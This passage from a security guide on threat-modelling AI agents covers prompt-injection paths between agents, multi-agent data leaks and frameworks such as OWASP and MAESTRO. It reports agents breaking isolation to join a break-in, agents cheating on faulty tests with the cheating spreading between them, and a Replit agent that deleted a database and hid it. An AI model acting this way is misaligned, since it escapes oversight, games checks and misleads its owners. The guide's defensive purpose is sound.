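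Owners can slow the build-up of labels by starting a new session for each task. Costa and colleagues also mention research on identifying which parts of the context influenced an answer and regenerating the answer from those parts alone, so that it carries only their labels.

### Leaks through choices

Labels track the content an agent sends, but an agent can also reveal a secret by what it chooses to do. Suppose the build-failure agent posts "Build failed, see the logs" when the logs contain a customer's name and posts nothing when they don't. The comment contains no private text, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer from it that the logs contain a customer's name.

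Costa and colleagues prove that their tracking guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which leaves this kind of leak out. Take two databases, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂),

where =_L means "looks the same to someone who sees only public data". The definition holds the sequence g fixed. It does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's having chosen g over some other sequence, or from how long the agent took.

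A stronger property, non-interference, would also cover the choice. To enforce it, a system would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, so the build-failure agent could never comment. Costa and colleagues consider explicit secrecy a practical compromise, similar to one that web browsers make. It is reasonable when each choice reveals a bit or two, but weaker if an attacker can trigger the agent thousands of times and combine the bits.

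### Wrong labels

The proof assumes that the labels are right. For email, Costa and colleagues took the permitted readers to be the sender and the recipients, although someone may have shared the message more widely. That error only makes the agent too cautious. But a label that is too permissive opens an exfiltration path, as would happen in ForcedLeak if the owner labelled the whole customer database as trusted.

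Fides also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it would offer little protection against the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration. Costa and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled data a default label, which a system might raise from untrusted to trusted after a filter finds no injection. They warn that this weakens the guarantee. If an attacker's text gets past the filter, it enters the context with a trusted label, and every later check relies on that label.

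Even with correct labels, the model can make a bad decision on trusted data. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Fides hid a transaction's subject line from the model because that text was untrusted. The model did not open it, judged the transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

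## What changes when agents work together?

Companies often divide a job among several agents, each with its own tools and permissions, so that no agent can do serious harm alone. This protection fails if the agents can combine their tools and permissions. For example, an agent that reads customer records and another that posts publicly can together publish the records. A reviewer who examines each agent separately will find it doing its job.

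### A route chosen before the data arrives

Snyk constructed an example of this failure in which an orchestrator passes requests to three specialist agents in a reporting pipeline. The analyst agent queries the customer database, the report writer produces internal documents, and the communications agent posts on Slack. None of the specialists can access what the others can. The designers expected customer data to go from the analyst to the report writer and stay inside the company.

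A user asks for a report on the top five customers by account value and wants the insights shared "with the team on Slack". The run goes like this:

1. The orchestrator finds the word "slack" in the request and chooses the route that ends with the communications agent.
2. The analyst agent queries the database and returns the customers' names, email addresses and balances.
3. The pipeline's code puts the words "Share this to #public" in front of this output and passes it on. Nothing checks what the output contains.
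4. The communications agent posts the list in a channel that partners and contractors can read.

The keyword test stands in for a language model's decision in a real system. A model deciding at the same moment would have had the same problem, because the data did not exist yet.

An ordinary code review could have caught the mistake, since the user asked for "the team" and the code names the public channel. But that line of code is part of the handoff rather than either agent, so separate reviews of the agents would not cover it. The handoff also delivers the analyst's output as a user message, so an instruction hidden in a customer's record would reach the communications agent with a user's priority. Snyk does not discuss this second weakness.

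An information-flow label on the records would have blocked the post if the label had stayed with the data through the handoff. The owner could also have the orchestrator choose the route after the analyst finishes. This would add little delay here, because the communications agent has to wait for the analyst anyway.

### A download between the grant and the revocation

In Snyk's second constructed example, the agents exchange no messages at all. An access manager grants people access to documents, and a compliance agent revokes any grant that breaks company policy. Both agents change the same access table. A contractor without the necessary clearance asks for a confidential financial report, supposedly for a board presentation. Snyk's log gives these times:

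| Seconds after the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | The compliance agent starts its check |
| 1.99 | The access manager finishes granting access |
| 2.65 | The contractor finishes downloading the report |
| 3.72 | The compliance agent finishes revoking access |

At the end, the access table is correct and the log is complete, but the contractor has the report. Tests that run the agents one after the other would miss the problem.

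Programmers call this a race condition, and it is much older than language models. Agents make it worse because a model can take seconds to respond, leaving more time for something to happen in between. Snyk wrote delays into the code to make the download fall in that gap, so the example shows that the sequence is possible but not how often it would occur.

Snyk says that both agents work correctly and that the access manager checks clearance. In the log, however, the access manager's first action is to grant access. A review of that agent alone could have found the missing check. The owner could make the access manager check clearance first, or keep every grant pending until the compliance agent has finished. In this run, waiting would have delayed access by about 1.7 seconds.

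### Drawing the influence graph

*MAS-Shield* (2025) represents a multi-agent system as a directed graph, in which an edge from one agent to another means that the first can send messages or intermediate results to the second. By this definition, Snyk's access manager and compliance agent have no connection. Threat analysts need a broader definition, in which an edge exists if anything the first agent writes can affect what the second reads or does. Shared tables, files, memories and routing decisions then all produce edges.

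A system of n agents needs n separate reviews but can have up to n(n − 1) arrows from one agent to another. A single store that every agent can read and write adds all of them at once.

The analyst marks the agents most exposed to outsiders and the agents with the most powerful tools, then looks for paths from exposure to power. Schneider gives a hypothetical customer service system with four agents that suits this exercise:

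| Agent | What it reads | What it can do | Whom it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Customers' messages and attachments | Route requests | Knowledge and transaction agents |
| Knowledge | Documents, past tickets, triage's messages | Look up information | Transaction agent |
| Transaction | Messages from the other agents | Change accounts and move money | Supervisor, through its records |
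| Supervisor | Requests for approval and activity logs | Coordinate and approve | All the others |

In Schneider's attack, a customer hides instructions in a support request. The triage agent follows them and includes the attacker's text in its message to the knowledge agent. The knowledge agent retrieves genuine information and passes it on with the attacker's text. The transaction agent treats the request as already validated by its peers and makes an unauthorised change to an account. The supervisor logs the change as legitimate because every message followed the agreed protocol.

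The triage agent is the most exposed, and the transaction agent is the most powerful. Schneider calls the connection between them a "trust bridge". If the direct link were removed, an attacker could still reach the transaction agent through the knowledge agent. Even cutting off triage completely would leave a path, because customers write the tickets that the knowledge agent later retrieves. Dehghantanha warns that the same risk can arise through several interaction paths, and advises evaluators to check whether the harmful outcome occurs. For this system, a tester would try to cause an unauthorised account change through every path in the graph.

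Drawing such a graph by hand is impractical for large systems. According to *LLM agents security duality*, the ATAG framework automates part of the search by extending an older attack-graph generator with the connections between agents and rules for how they interact. The program can search only the connections it is given, so someone still has to find the shared stores.

### Messages and shared memory are inputs

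Agents often trust their peers by default. Schneider proposes giving a message no more trust than the least trustworthy input its sender has read. The transaction agent should therefore treat a message from the triage agent as if a customer had written it. Similarly, a note in shared memory should get no more trust than the least trustworthy text it draws on.

Messages between agents can also expose data without any attack. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business, counts a channel as leaking in a run if at least one sensitive field passes through it improperly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, across the five models tested on AgentLeak, messages between agents leaked at a rate of 68.8%, and checking only the final output missed 41.7% of violations. Some of the leaked data may have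 reached only another internal agent, so a leak is not necessarily a theft, but that agent may have an outbound channel that the sender lacks.

Testing each part separately, like reviewing each agent separately, can miss problems that arise between them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that a system can pass separate tests of its database queries, memory and resistance to injection, and still leak data. A value might go from the database into memory and later to another agent, a path that none of the three tests covers.

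### Isolation that turned out to be false

An influence graph can also omit an arrow between two agents because everyone believes they are isolated. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with agents it intended to keep apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the independent evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

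A graph of the intended design would have had no arrows between these agents, but a board that all 1,200 could read and write added more than 1.4 million.

Messages between agents affected what they did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. One agent paused because it recognised that an action was outside its task. Another then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

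OpenAI also says that an internal team had seen message-board activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed. A threat model must therefore treat isolation as a claim that needs testing. For example, a tester can put a harmless marker in one agent's workspace and check whether any other agent can find it, including through shared services. OpenAI notes in its technical report that several seemingly unrelated changes can together open a gap, so the test needs repeating. OpenAI recommends continuously using AI agents to attack the organisation's own protections.

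The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their abilities, and the 898 test tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall by a factor of more than 100 with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often an office assistant would join an attack, but shared services can undermine isolation in an office too.

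### Cheating that spreads between agents

It is hard to tell from the incident how much the agents changed one another's behaviour. Anderson observes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. An experiment that controls what each agent sees can separate the agents' influence on one another from any prior inclination to cheat.

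Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway.

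In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty. The table gives the main comparisons.

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated | Comparison group | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | Only honest work in the record | 4% |
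| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | The same cheat without the note | 96% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, in the same conversation | 70% | An empty record on the earlier problem | 32% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a large network | 44% | No cheating neighbour | 2% |

Some agents also cheated before seeing anyone else do it. In the first round of one team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. An analyst should therefore examine how the owner describes success as well as what the agents say to one another.

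The last row of the table comes from Vaid's 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours but no labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because Vaid controlled only the planted agents, and the rest acquired cheating neighbours over the rounds.

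Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against their spread. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

The timing of honest agents' warnings mattered. With a warning in the team chat, 20% cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Handing the next problem to a new agent with only the first agent's notes also helped, as 39% then cheated, close to the 32% in the comparison group.

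The figures come mostly from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which accounts for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports on a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. No cheat had been planted, but one agent found a way to exploit the automatic grader. The method spread in 27 minutes, and 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to. A quarter of the agents reported the cheating but, as Vaid notes, had no tools to stop it.

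### Controls and what they cost

#### Validated messages

Schneider recommends that every agent validate incoming messages, whoever sent them. In the customer service system, the triage agent could fill in a form with an account number, a type of request and an amount, and ordinary code could reject anything else. This leaves little room for hidden instructions, but customers whose problems don't fit the form would need help from a person.

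A message between agents can be correctly formatted and still contain wrong information. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe an agent that picks the wrong user ID out of a conversation. The next agent assumes the ID is valid and opens the wrong account. The code therefore has to check the account against the customer's log-in as well as check the message's format. A signature on the message would prove which agent sent it, but not that the account is right.

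Checking messages one at a time also misses individually harmless facts that reveal sensitive information when combined. If one agent gives a team's total pay for May and another gives the total for June, after one person has left, anyone with both figures can estimate that person's salary. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) includes test cases in which items are sensitive only when disclosed together. A check can catch such combinations only if it tracks what information the recipient already has.

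#### Separated privileges

Schneider would also put triage and the transaction agent in separate trust domains, so that triage cannot instruct the transaction agent directly, and would require a person to approve sensitive changes. Separation limits what an attacker gains by taking over one agent, but the agents still have to share some data to do their work. *PiSAs* (2026) tested systems in which several users share agents, and found that dividing up the system or its memory moved privacy violations elsewhere instead of eliminating them. The tests involved cooperative users and no attackers, so the violations came from ordinary work.

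Human approval takes more work with every agent added. Nguyen and colleagues describe a five-agent workflow that turns one operation into five approval requests. Each screen shows only one agent's tools, not the whole chain. Schneider suggests increasing scrutiny when people approve more than 95% of requests, and requiring a second approval for transactions above a set value. Both measures add to the approvers' work. A single request to approve the final change, shown beside the customer's original message, would give the approver more information and interrupt them less.

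#### Monitoring whole sequences

A monitor that checks each agent separately would have found nothing wrong in Schneider's scenario, because each agent did its normal job. The triage agent routed the request, the knowledge agent retrieved information and the transaction agent changed an account. Anderson makes the same point about attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces for different agents. The monitor has to connect the agents' actions and compare them with what the customer originally asked for. This requires a shared identifier for each request and logs that cover messages and memory as well as tool calls. These logs collect sensitive data from every agent in one place, so they need protection too.

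Reading long sequences is expensive. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. They relied on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and some of the activity was missing from their data. They were investigating after the event, but a monitor meant to prevent harm has to finish its check before the last step. Snyk's pipeline published the customer list about five seconds after the request. An owner can limit the cost by holding only actions that are hard to undo, such as public posts and payments, until the monitor has checked the sequence that led to them, though this delays those actions.

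## Which threat-modelling frameworks exist, and how do they differ?

Once a team has recorded what its agent reads, decides and does, it can compare the record with a published framework to see what it has overlooked. Most frameworks for agents date from 2025 or 2026. Some list threats, some map the parts of a system, some set out a procedure, and one classifies agents by how much they are allowed to do without human involvement. Many combine two of these functions, but a team may well need more than one framework.

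### What each framework gives an analyst

The most common frameworks are lists of threats. OWASP's guide *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations* describes 17 threats, and OWASP also publishes a shorter list of risks, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATFAA, by Narajala and Narayan, groups nine threats into five domains and comes with a set of defences called SHIELD.

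Some frameworks map an agent system to show the analyst where to look for threats. Ken Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) introduced MAESTRO, which divides the system into layers and is published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Google's SAIF map and Schneider's five zones serve a similar purpose but divide the system differently.

An analyst who wants a procedure can apply STRIDE to a data-flow diagram or use one of its extensions, STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE. MATRA, the method behind the booking-agent examples, identifies threats and then ranks the resulting risks. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a scoping matrix that classifies agents by autonomy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents, which fit none of these groups.

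| Framework | Publisher and date | Unit of analysis | Output | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Microsoft, 1999 | An element of a data-flow diagram | Threats in six categories | Attacks that cross several elements |
| *Threats and Mitigations* 1.1 | OWASP, December 2025 | A capability of the agent | Up to 17 threats, with defences | The path an attack takes through a particular system |
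| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, December 2025 | A type of risk | Ten priorities | Threats outside the ten |
| MAESTRO 1 | Cloud Security Alliance, February 2025 | One of seven layers | Threats within and between layers | A way to find the paths between layers |
| MAESTRO 2 | Cloud Security Alliance, June 2026 | One of ten layers in three domains | The same, with central controls | More layers to work through |
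| ATLAS | MITRE; agent techniques added from October 2025 | An attacker's technique | Shared names for steps in an attack | Accidents with no attacker |
| ATFAA and SHIELD | Narajala and Narayan, April 2025 | A domain of agent behaviour | Nine threats and six defences | The path through a particular system |
| STRIDE-AI | Mauri and Damiani, 2022 | An asset in machine learning, such as training data | Failures sorted by STRIDE category | Agents that choose and call tools |
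| ASTRIDE | Academic researchers, December 2025 | An architecture diagram | Threats found by AI models | Anything missing from the diagram |
| Scoping matrix | AWS, November 2025 | The agent's autonomy | One of four scopes, with suitable controls | Leaks from agents with little autonomy |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST, February 2026 | Standards for the industry | Standards and guidance | It is not a method for analysing a system |

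### OWASP's guide to threats and mitigations

OWASP wrote the guide for people who build and defend agents. It starts from a reference architecture, a drawing of the parts that a typical agent has:

- the application that contains the agent's code and accepts text, files, images or sound;
- one or more language models, on the same machine or elsewhere;
- the functions, tools and outside services that the agent calls;
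- storage for long-term memory;
- other sources of data, such as the index that a retriever searches.

A second drawing adds more agents, the messages between them and sometimes a coordinating agent. The analyst compares the drawings with their own system to see which of the 17 threats could apply.

The guide covers only threats that agents introduce or change. OWASP refers readers to six other documents for everything else, including weaknesses in retrieval. This keeps the guide manageable, but a team that uses it alone has not covered the ordinary software around its agent.

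The analyst identifies threats by answering six questions, which are shortened in the table. If the answer is "yes", the threats listed beside that question need examining.

| Question | Threats to examine |
|---|---|
| Does the agent decide for itself which steps to take? | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation; T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T8 Repudiation and untraceability |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory poisoning; T5 Cascading hallucination, in which the agent stores or passes on something it invented and later builds on it |
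| Does it act through tools, commands or outside systems? | T2 Tool misuse; T3 Privilege compromise; T4 Resource overload; T11 Unexpected code execution; T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse; T17 Supply chain compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation |
| Does it need people to take part? | T10 Overwhelming human reviewers; T15 Human manipulation |
| Does it depend on several agents working together? | T12 Agent communication poisoning; T13 Rogue agents; T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems |

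The questions are quick to answer, and each threat comes with several short scenarios. In one T9 scenario, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to call company services directly. The attacker never interacts with the model, so the model's training and filters make no difference. A team that had thought only about prompt injection could easily miss this threat.

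OWASP's questions don't cover who can write to the agent's context. Planted instructions fall under T6, which an analyst reaches by answering that the agent decides its own steps. Someone reviewing Copilot before EchoLeak might reasonably have answered "no", because Copilot only searched and replied. The third question would still have led them to tool misuse, but it would be safer to ask directly whether strangers can add text to the agent's context.

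The guide groups its defences into six "playbooks", each with measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. Some measures are specific enough to build, such as recording the source of every memory update and keeping snapshots so the owner can undo a bad update. Others, such as "probabilistic truth-checking" of new memories, leave most of the design to the reader.

In version 1.1, OWASP still says that it has introduced no new supply-chain threat because its list for language models already covers the subject, but the table of threats now includes one, T17.

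### The example of an office assistant

OWASP applies the list to three imaginary systems: a set of home security cameras, an agent that processes expense claims, and an "enterprise copilot" with access to an employee's email, files, calendar and customer records. For the copilot it lists 11 threats, including these:

- **T1:** a planted instruction enters the copilot's memory and sends data out whenever the employee uses it.
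- **T2:** a planted instruction makes the copilot search for sensitive data and put it in a calendar invitation to the attacker.
- **T6:** an email makes the copilot show the employee a link that contains sensitive data, which leaks when the employee clicks.
- **T7:** the copilot sends data to the attacker while giving the employee the email summary they asked for.
- **T15:** the copilot gives the employee the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's, and the employee makes the payment.

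The calendar invitation is a good example of an outbound channel a team may not have listed. But 8 of the 11 threats have examples that begin with indirect prompt injection, so the entries mostly describe different results of one cause. A team that assigned each entry to a different engineer could end up with eight partial fixes and nobody responsible for separating strangers' text from the copilot's authority. Counting the entries would also overstate the number of separate weaknesses.

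The example does not specify whether the calendar tool can invite outsiders or which files the copilot may read. The analyst has to supply these details because they determine whether the attack is possible.

### T-numbers and ASI numbers

OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in the same month as version 1.1 of the guide. The Top 10 has its own codes, ASI01 to ASI10, named after the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that wrote both documents. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes the Top 10 as a compass for the top risks, based on both reported incidents and expert opinion. The guide instead aims to describe every threat that agents create or change. For each ASI code, the table also gives the T-numbers with the closest definitions.

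| Code | Risk | What happens | Closest T-numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do | T6 |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | T2 |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses or leaks access it should not have passed on | T3, T9 |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, prompt or agent changes behaviour | T17 |
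| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | T11 |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False or hostile content influences later decisions | T1 |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | T5 |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person trusts the agent too much and approves something harmful | T15 |
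| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts against its purpose | T7, T13 |

Resource overload, untraceable actions and overwhelmed reviewers each have a T-number but no separate heading in the Top 10, so a team using only the Top 10 would need another reminder to check its logs.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reports that the Top 10 also introduces "least agency", the principle that an agent should have only as much autonomy as its task requires. This goes further than least privilege. For example, the booking agent may need permission to cancel bookings but not the freedom to decide when to cancel them.

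The categories overlap so much that two OWASP documents classify the same incidents differently. In one incident, an attacker inserted a prompt into Amazon's Q programming agent that told it to wipe the user's system, and Amazon unknowingly published the altered version. The guide classifies this as supply chain compromise, while *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives it as its example of tool misuse. In another, a programming agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database and then concealed the failure. The guide also classifies this as supply chain compromise, while the *Top 10* gives it as an example of a rogue agent.

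Either label is defensible, since the Amazon attacker got in through the supply chain and tried to misuse a tool. The inconsistency matters mainly when someone counts incidents by code, because the totals depend on whether they classify each incident by how the attacker got in or by the damage.

OWASP (2025) says more than 100 people contributed to the Top 10 and that its reviewers included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Several companies that endorsed it sell security for agents. Wide agreement helps create a shared vocabulary, but it is not evidence that teams using the list find more threats. In late November 2026, OWASP's page for the Top 10 still carried the December 2025 edition.

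### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Huang proposed it after comparing six older frameworks, including STRIDE, PASTA and LINDDUN. PASTA is a seven-stage method that examines attackers' motives and the effect on a business. LINDDUN covers privacy and has categories for linking pieces of data and identifying people, so it would suit the assistant that infers a relationship from calendars, locations and emails. Huang considers all six useful but finds they give too little guidance on unpredictable decisions, attacks on machine learning and interaction between agents.

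MAESTRO covers these subjects and the surrounding technology by dividing the system into seven layers.

| Layer | What belongs to it | An example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model or other core model | A hidden trigger, placed in training, changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, stored documents and retrieval | An attacker alters the documents that the agent retrieves |
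| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits developers use to build agents | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, cloud accounts and the software that runs the agent | An attacker takes over computing power to mine cryptocurrency |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | A log exposes sensitive data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to every other layer, including AI agents that do security work | An attacker learns how to avoid the security agent |
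| 7. Agent ecosystem | Business applications, users and marketplaces for agents | A false entry in a registry leads users to a malicious agent |

The analyst assigns the system's components to layers, goes through the threats for each layer, and then looks for threats that cross layers. Next, they rate each threat by likelihood and impact, plan defences, and implement them while monitoring for changes.

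Huang lists 50 threats by layer, 13 of them in the agent ecosystem. The list includes threats that an analyst focused on prompts may miss, such as tampering with the test results that persuade an owner to release an agent. It also includes many that have little to do with agents, such as hijacking servers to mine cryptocurrency. It does not mention indirect prompt injection by name, although most of the attacks on agents in OWASP's example start that way. An analyst could file it under goal manipulation in layer 7 or attacks on input validation in layer 3, but only if they already knew about it.

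### Threats that cross layers

Huang's example of a cross-layer attack starts with a flaw in the containers that run an agent (layer 4). The attacker uses it to reach the running agent and put false records into its data store (layer 2). When the owner later trains the model on that data, the false records change the model (layer 1). People who review the three layers separately might find the container flaw, the agent's unchecked writes to the data store and the unchecked training data without connecting them.

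There are five types of cross-layer threat in MAESTRO:

- an attack on the supply chain, in which a bad component in one layer affects others;
- lateral movement, in which an attacker uses access to one layer to get into another;
- privilege escalation across layers;
- leakage of one layer's data through another;
- a wrong goal in one agent that spreads to other agents.

This step addresses the weakness of component reviews that EchoLeak exposed. Huang says little about how to do it beyond analysing how layers interact and considering how a weakness in one could affect others. Seven layers make 21 pairs, and an attack such as Huang's involves three layers in a particular order. An analyst searching systematically still needs a data-flow diagram or a record for each component.

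Dividing a system into layers can also obscure a path that stays within one layer. Snyk's reporting pipeline passed customer data from one agent to another and then to a public channel. An analyst might place both agents in layer 7 and see no crossing between layers.

### What version 2 changes

The Cloud Security Alliance released a second version for open peer review on 22 June 2026. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), it has ten layers in three domains. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), the paper with the architecture that version 2 follows, names the domains:

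- Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge (layers 1 to 3);
- Agency, Environment, and Execution (layers 4 to 7);
- Governance and Accountability (layers 8 to 10).

The four layers of the middle domain cover the agent's own activity. Version 1 split that activity between layer 3, for frameworks, and layer 7, for the very broad ecosystem.

Version 2 also adds a central "Trust Control Plane", which decides what the other parts of the system may do. Layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management extend across the system and enforce the plane's decisions. This moves MAESTRO closer to recommending a design as well as analysing one, because a team without a central control plane would have to build one or explain what does the same job.

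The new version describes a compromised agent as an insider that has legitimate credentials and works at machine speed. This description fits the confused-deputy problem better than version 1 did, because the danger an insider poses depends on their access. The accompanying architecture paper adds threat models for different types of agent, a table of controls, and a six-level scale for rating the maturity of an organisation's security. It also relates its controls to OWASP's Top 10.

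Layer 4 was deployment and infrastructure in version 1 but belongs to the domain of agency, environment and execution in version 2. A note labelled only "layer 4 threat" is now ambiguous, so teams with older threat models need to check which version they used.

### Is MAESTRO too large?

OWASP says in its guide that it did not adopt MAESTRO because methods can create "cognitive barriers" for newcomers and because MAESTRO covers ordinary application and machine-learning threats as well as those specific to agents. Huang is one of the guide's core contributors, and OWASP still calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE and recommends that practitioners consider it.

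A team may spend so much time filling in layers that it has little left for the few paths that matter. Version 2 adds to the work, since its ten layers make 45 pairs. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of an online playbook, adds more with a list of 57 items: OWASP's first 15 threats, 30 numbered threats of its own and 12 "blindspots". The blindspots include tool descriptions that change after approval and permissions that change between the check and the action. Both are real problems that a short list could omit, which partly justifies the length.

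The playbook's threat numbers also overlap with OWASP's. The playbook numbers its own threats between T16 and T47, while version 1.1 of OWASP's guide uses T16 and T17 for threats it added independently. A citation of "T16" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the document. The playbook warns that its numbers are local and may diverge from OWASP's.

Resilient Cyber's *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely* anticipates the complaint that this is "yet another framework" and answers, following Huang, that agents have features existing frameworks do not address. This is a fair reason to add new threats to the older lists, but it does not show that a team needs seven or ten layers to find them.

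Software could do some of the threat modelling. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes TITO, a program that scans code for threats and originally used a version of STRIDE. It would then flag a database query as a possible SQL injection, but did not detect that the query's values came from a model's tool call, which depended on user input that had crossed three trust boundaries unchecked. According to the article, MAESTRO's categories made the program look for such chains.

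That is a useful improvement, but tracing where a value came from is data-flow analysis. An analyst with a good diagram could trace the same chain and call the result elevation of privilege. The comparison is better evidence for adding knowledge of agents to a scanner than for any particular number of layers.

A framework's size matters less for a large system than for a small one. Bishop Fox's travel assistant needed layers only once it called outside vendors' systems. A company that trains its own models, runs its own servers and lets agents find one another through a registry has components in every layer. The owner of one assistant on a supplier's platform cannot inspect most of those layers and would do better to start with OWASP's six questions.

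### ATLAS, ATFAA and the extensions of STRIDE

ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques and groups them by purpose, such as gaining access or stealing data. In October 2025, MITRE and the security company Zenity began adding techniques for agents, including poisoning an agent's context and sending data out through one of its tools. The shared names help investigators compare incidents and testers plan realistic attacks. ATLAS covers only attacks, so an analyst looking for accidents, like the one in which an agent cancelled paid bookings, needs a different framework.

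Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* treats ATLAS, OWASP's work and MAESTRO as three complementary views. It counts 15 threats in OWASP's list, but version 1.1 of that list has 17. Such totals go out of date quickly and depend on how finely each publisher divides its categories, so they are a poor way to compare coverage.

ATFAA's five domains are the agent's reasoning, persistence over time, execution of actions, trust boundaries and evasion of oversight. The web article *AI Agentic Threat Modeling* by Augment Code, a company that sells programming agents, singles out persistence as a domain that STRIDE lacks. STRIDE's tampering category covers a change to a stored note but not the delay before the note takes effect. OWASP lists this problem as T1. SHIELD, the set of defences that accompanies ATFAA, includes segmenting systems, checking data integrity and keeping logs that nobody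 can alter.

STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE extend STRIDE for different purposes. STRIDE-AI applies the six STRIDE categories to the assets involved in building a machine-learning system, such as training data and the finished model, to identify how each could fail. It predates agents that call tools, so it does not trace how text on a web page can become a command. ASTRIDE adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls. It uses AI models to identify threats from an architecture diagram.

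A separate category makes prompt injection hard to overlook. However, it describes a cause, while the other six describe results, so one attack will often need two labels, such as A for the planted instruction and information disclosure for the stolen data. Automation makes the analysis easier to repeat when the design changes, but it can cover only what the diagram includes.

### The AWS matrix and NIST's work

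AWS's matrix sorts agents into four scopes. In the first, an agent follows a human request and changes nothing. In the second, it can prepare changes, but a person must approve them. In the third, a person starts the task and the agent then acts without further approval. In the fourth, the agent can start tasks itself. For each scope, the matrix sets out controls in six areas, including identity, memory and logging.

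The classification helps an organisation with hundreds of agents decide which to examine first, and it prompts the organisation to ask who can start a task. If incoming email triggers the booking agent, for example, any stranger can start a task by sending a message. But autonomy is a poor measure of leak risk. Copilot would have ranked near the bottom of the scale at the time of EchoLeak. An owner should therefore consider what the agent reads and where its output goes before treating a low scope as a low risk.

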